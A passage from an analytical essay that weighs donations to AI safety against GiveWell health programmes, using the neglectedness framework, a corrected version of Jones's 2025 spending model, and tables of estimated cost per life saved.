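Defenders of the framework reply that its separate factors are easier to estimate than the overall value of a donation. Few people have any intuition about what $1,000 does for AI safety, while many can at least argue about what doubling the number of researchers would do. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* favours keeping the framework despite its faults. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* meets part of the criticism by redefining "neglectedness" as the good an additional person would do. This avoids treating an empty field as automatically promising, but it makes neglectedness mean the same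 thing as marginal value.

Dickens's position is the most convincing for AI safety in 2026. In 2017 the field was so small that its total budget was the most informative fact about it, but that figure is now almost no help to a donor choosing between Resolution and a three-month grant for an unknown researcher.

### How much should society spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what a society should spend on reducing AI existential risk if its members care only about their own survival. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

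In Jones's model, people spend a share of their income for ten years, and the danger comes at the end. The risk that remains is

> (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk if nothing is spent to reduce it (1% in the main case), φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove (half), x is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α by assuming, without offering evidence, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

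That answer conflicts with the paper's own value of life. After discounting, and after allowing for people being ten years older when the danger comes, Jones values an average remaining life at about 120 years of income. Removing the entire 1% risk would then be worth 1.2 years of income. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income but removes only a third of the risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years. The model seems to count only one year of lost consumption, although people pay for ten.

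The table corrects this by dividing the benefits by the ten years of payments. Its first column of results is Jones's, and the other two come from solving his equations again.

| Case | Jones's best share of GDP | Benefit of the first dollar, corrected | Best share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0% |
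| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |
| 3% risk (specialists' estimate) | not given | $1.27 | 2.7% |
| 10% risk (Ord's estimate) | not given | $4.23 | 15.8% |

Of the twelve cases Jones reports, only the one with a future generation still supports any spending. In the abstract of the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. On these inputs, that conclusion holds only if the starting risk is above about 2.6%.

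Some spending on a 1% risk could still be justified. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective per dollar than the first trillion. With logarithmic returns, it would be far more effective. The model therefore can't show whether $1.5 billion is too little, but it does show that a high risk can justify enormous budgets even under pessimistic assumptions about effectiveness. At the specialists' 3%, the corrected answer for the United States alone is about $800 billion a year.

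In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without relying on the value of future generations, and conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument concerns what governments owe their citizens, whereas donors can also save lives abroad for far less than $10 million each.

### Could the money do more good against malaria?

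GiveWell directs donations to health programmes in poor countries. Its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) lists $427 million in funding that GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives, at just under $5,000 each. The true cost per life is probably lower, because the total includes grants with other main aims. Estimates for individual programmes vary widely, and those for vitamin A supplements range from $1,000 to $8,500 per life.

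To compare AI safety with this, a donor needs to know how much of the risk an extra 1% of spending removes. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending over the whole period would remove at least 0.01% of the risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* is more optimistic. It counts effects in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and estimates that one more career averts 49 of them. The calculation assumes 350 people in the field, and that a field of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. A logarithmic curve reproduces the result:

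> 0.2 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 0.00005, or about 50 microdooms

With 2,500 people, which is closer to the current workforce, the answer falls to 7. If 100,000 people would cut the risk by only one percentage point, the answer falls further, to about 0.35. Changing the assumed ideal size to 10,000 raises the 7 only to about 9. The essay calls its models "extremely naive" and assumes a total risk above 20%. If the risk is 20%, its curve implies that 1% more people would remove about 0.09% of that risk, nine times Jones's minimum.

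The next table uses rounded versions of both assumptions, 0.01% and 0.1%. Raising spending of $1.5 billion a year by 1% for ten years costs $150 million. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, removing 0.01% of it gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average, at about $1,900 each. This assumes that the whole risk falls within the ten years and that budgets otherwise stay constant.

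| Estimate of extinction risk | 2017 budget, 0.01% | 2026 budget, 0.01% | 2026 budget, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | $13 per life | $1,900 | $190 |
| Specialists, 3% | $44 | $6,300 | $630 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $350 | $49,000 | $4,900 |

On the 2017 budget, AI safety costs less than $5,000 per life in every row, even if the work is only as effective as Jones's minimum. On the 2026 budget, it does so only with Ord's estimate, unless the work is more effective than that minimum. Premise 5, that an extra dollar for AI safety does more good than one for most other causes, was fairly likely to be true in 2017 if the work helped at all. It now depends on how effective the work is, which nobody has measured. The premise may still be true even if AI safety does less good per dollar than GiveWell's programmes, because those are among the best alternatives a donor has.

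The alternative, saving children's lives, may also get more expensive. Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, reports that the marginal cost per life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as new donations arrive. At $15,000, AI safety would also be more cost-effective using the specialists' estimate and Jones's minimum.

These figures still don't measure the same kind of thing, because nobody can count averted extinctions. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", but it can count nets and draw on trials that compared deaths with and without a programme. For example, it expected a $7.2 million grant in 2020 to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives.

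Claire Zabel, who launched Coefficient Giving's team on short timelines, adds in the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that estimates for AI safety go out of date too fast. One of the malaria studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years, but a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years. A group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

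AI safety work can also make the problem worse, which malaria nets hardly ever do. A safety technique can speed up development of the systems it was meant to control. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* advises people not to enter the field until they can explain how earlier safety work did damage and how they will avoid repeating it. If a project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to help. The last column of the table would then be much closer to the one before it.

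Spending $5 million on bed nets will probably save about a thousand people, while spending it on AI safety will almost certainly save nobody but has a tiny chance of helping to save everyone. Some donors treat the two as equal if the expected number of lives saved is the same, while others reasonably want more evidence before accepting such long odds. Donors who also value the people who would live after a prevented extinction will see a far larger benefit in AI safety, and may prefer it even on the superforecasters' estimate.

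A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a few years reduces the value of saving a child now by at most about 10%. That would raise GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved to the equivalent of roughly $5,600. Supporters of AI safety sometimes argue that malaria nets are worth little if AI soon kills everyone, but a donor would have to put the chance of extinction at about 50% for the cost to double.
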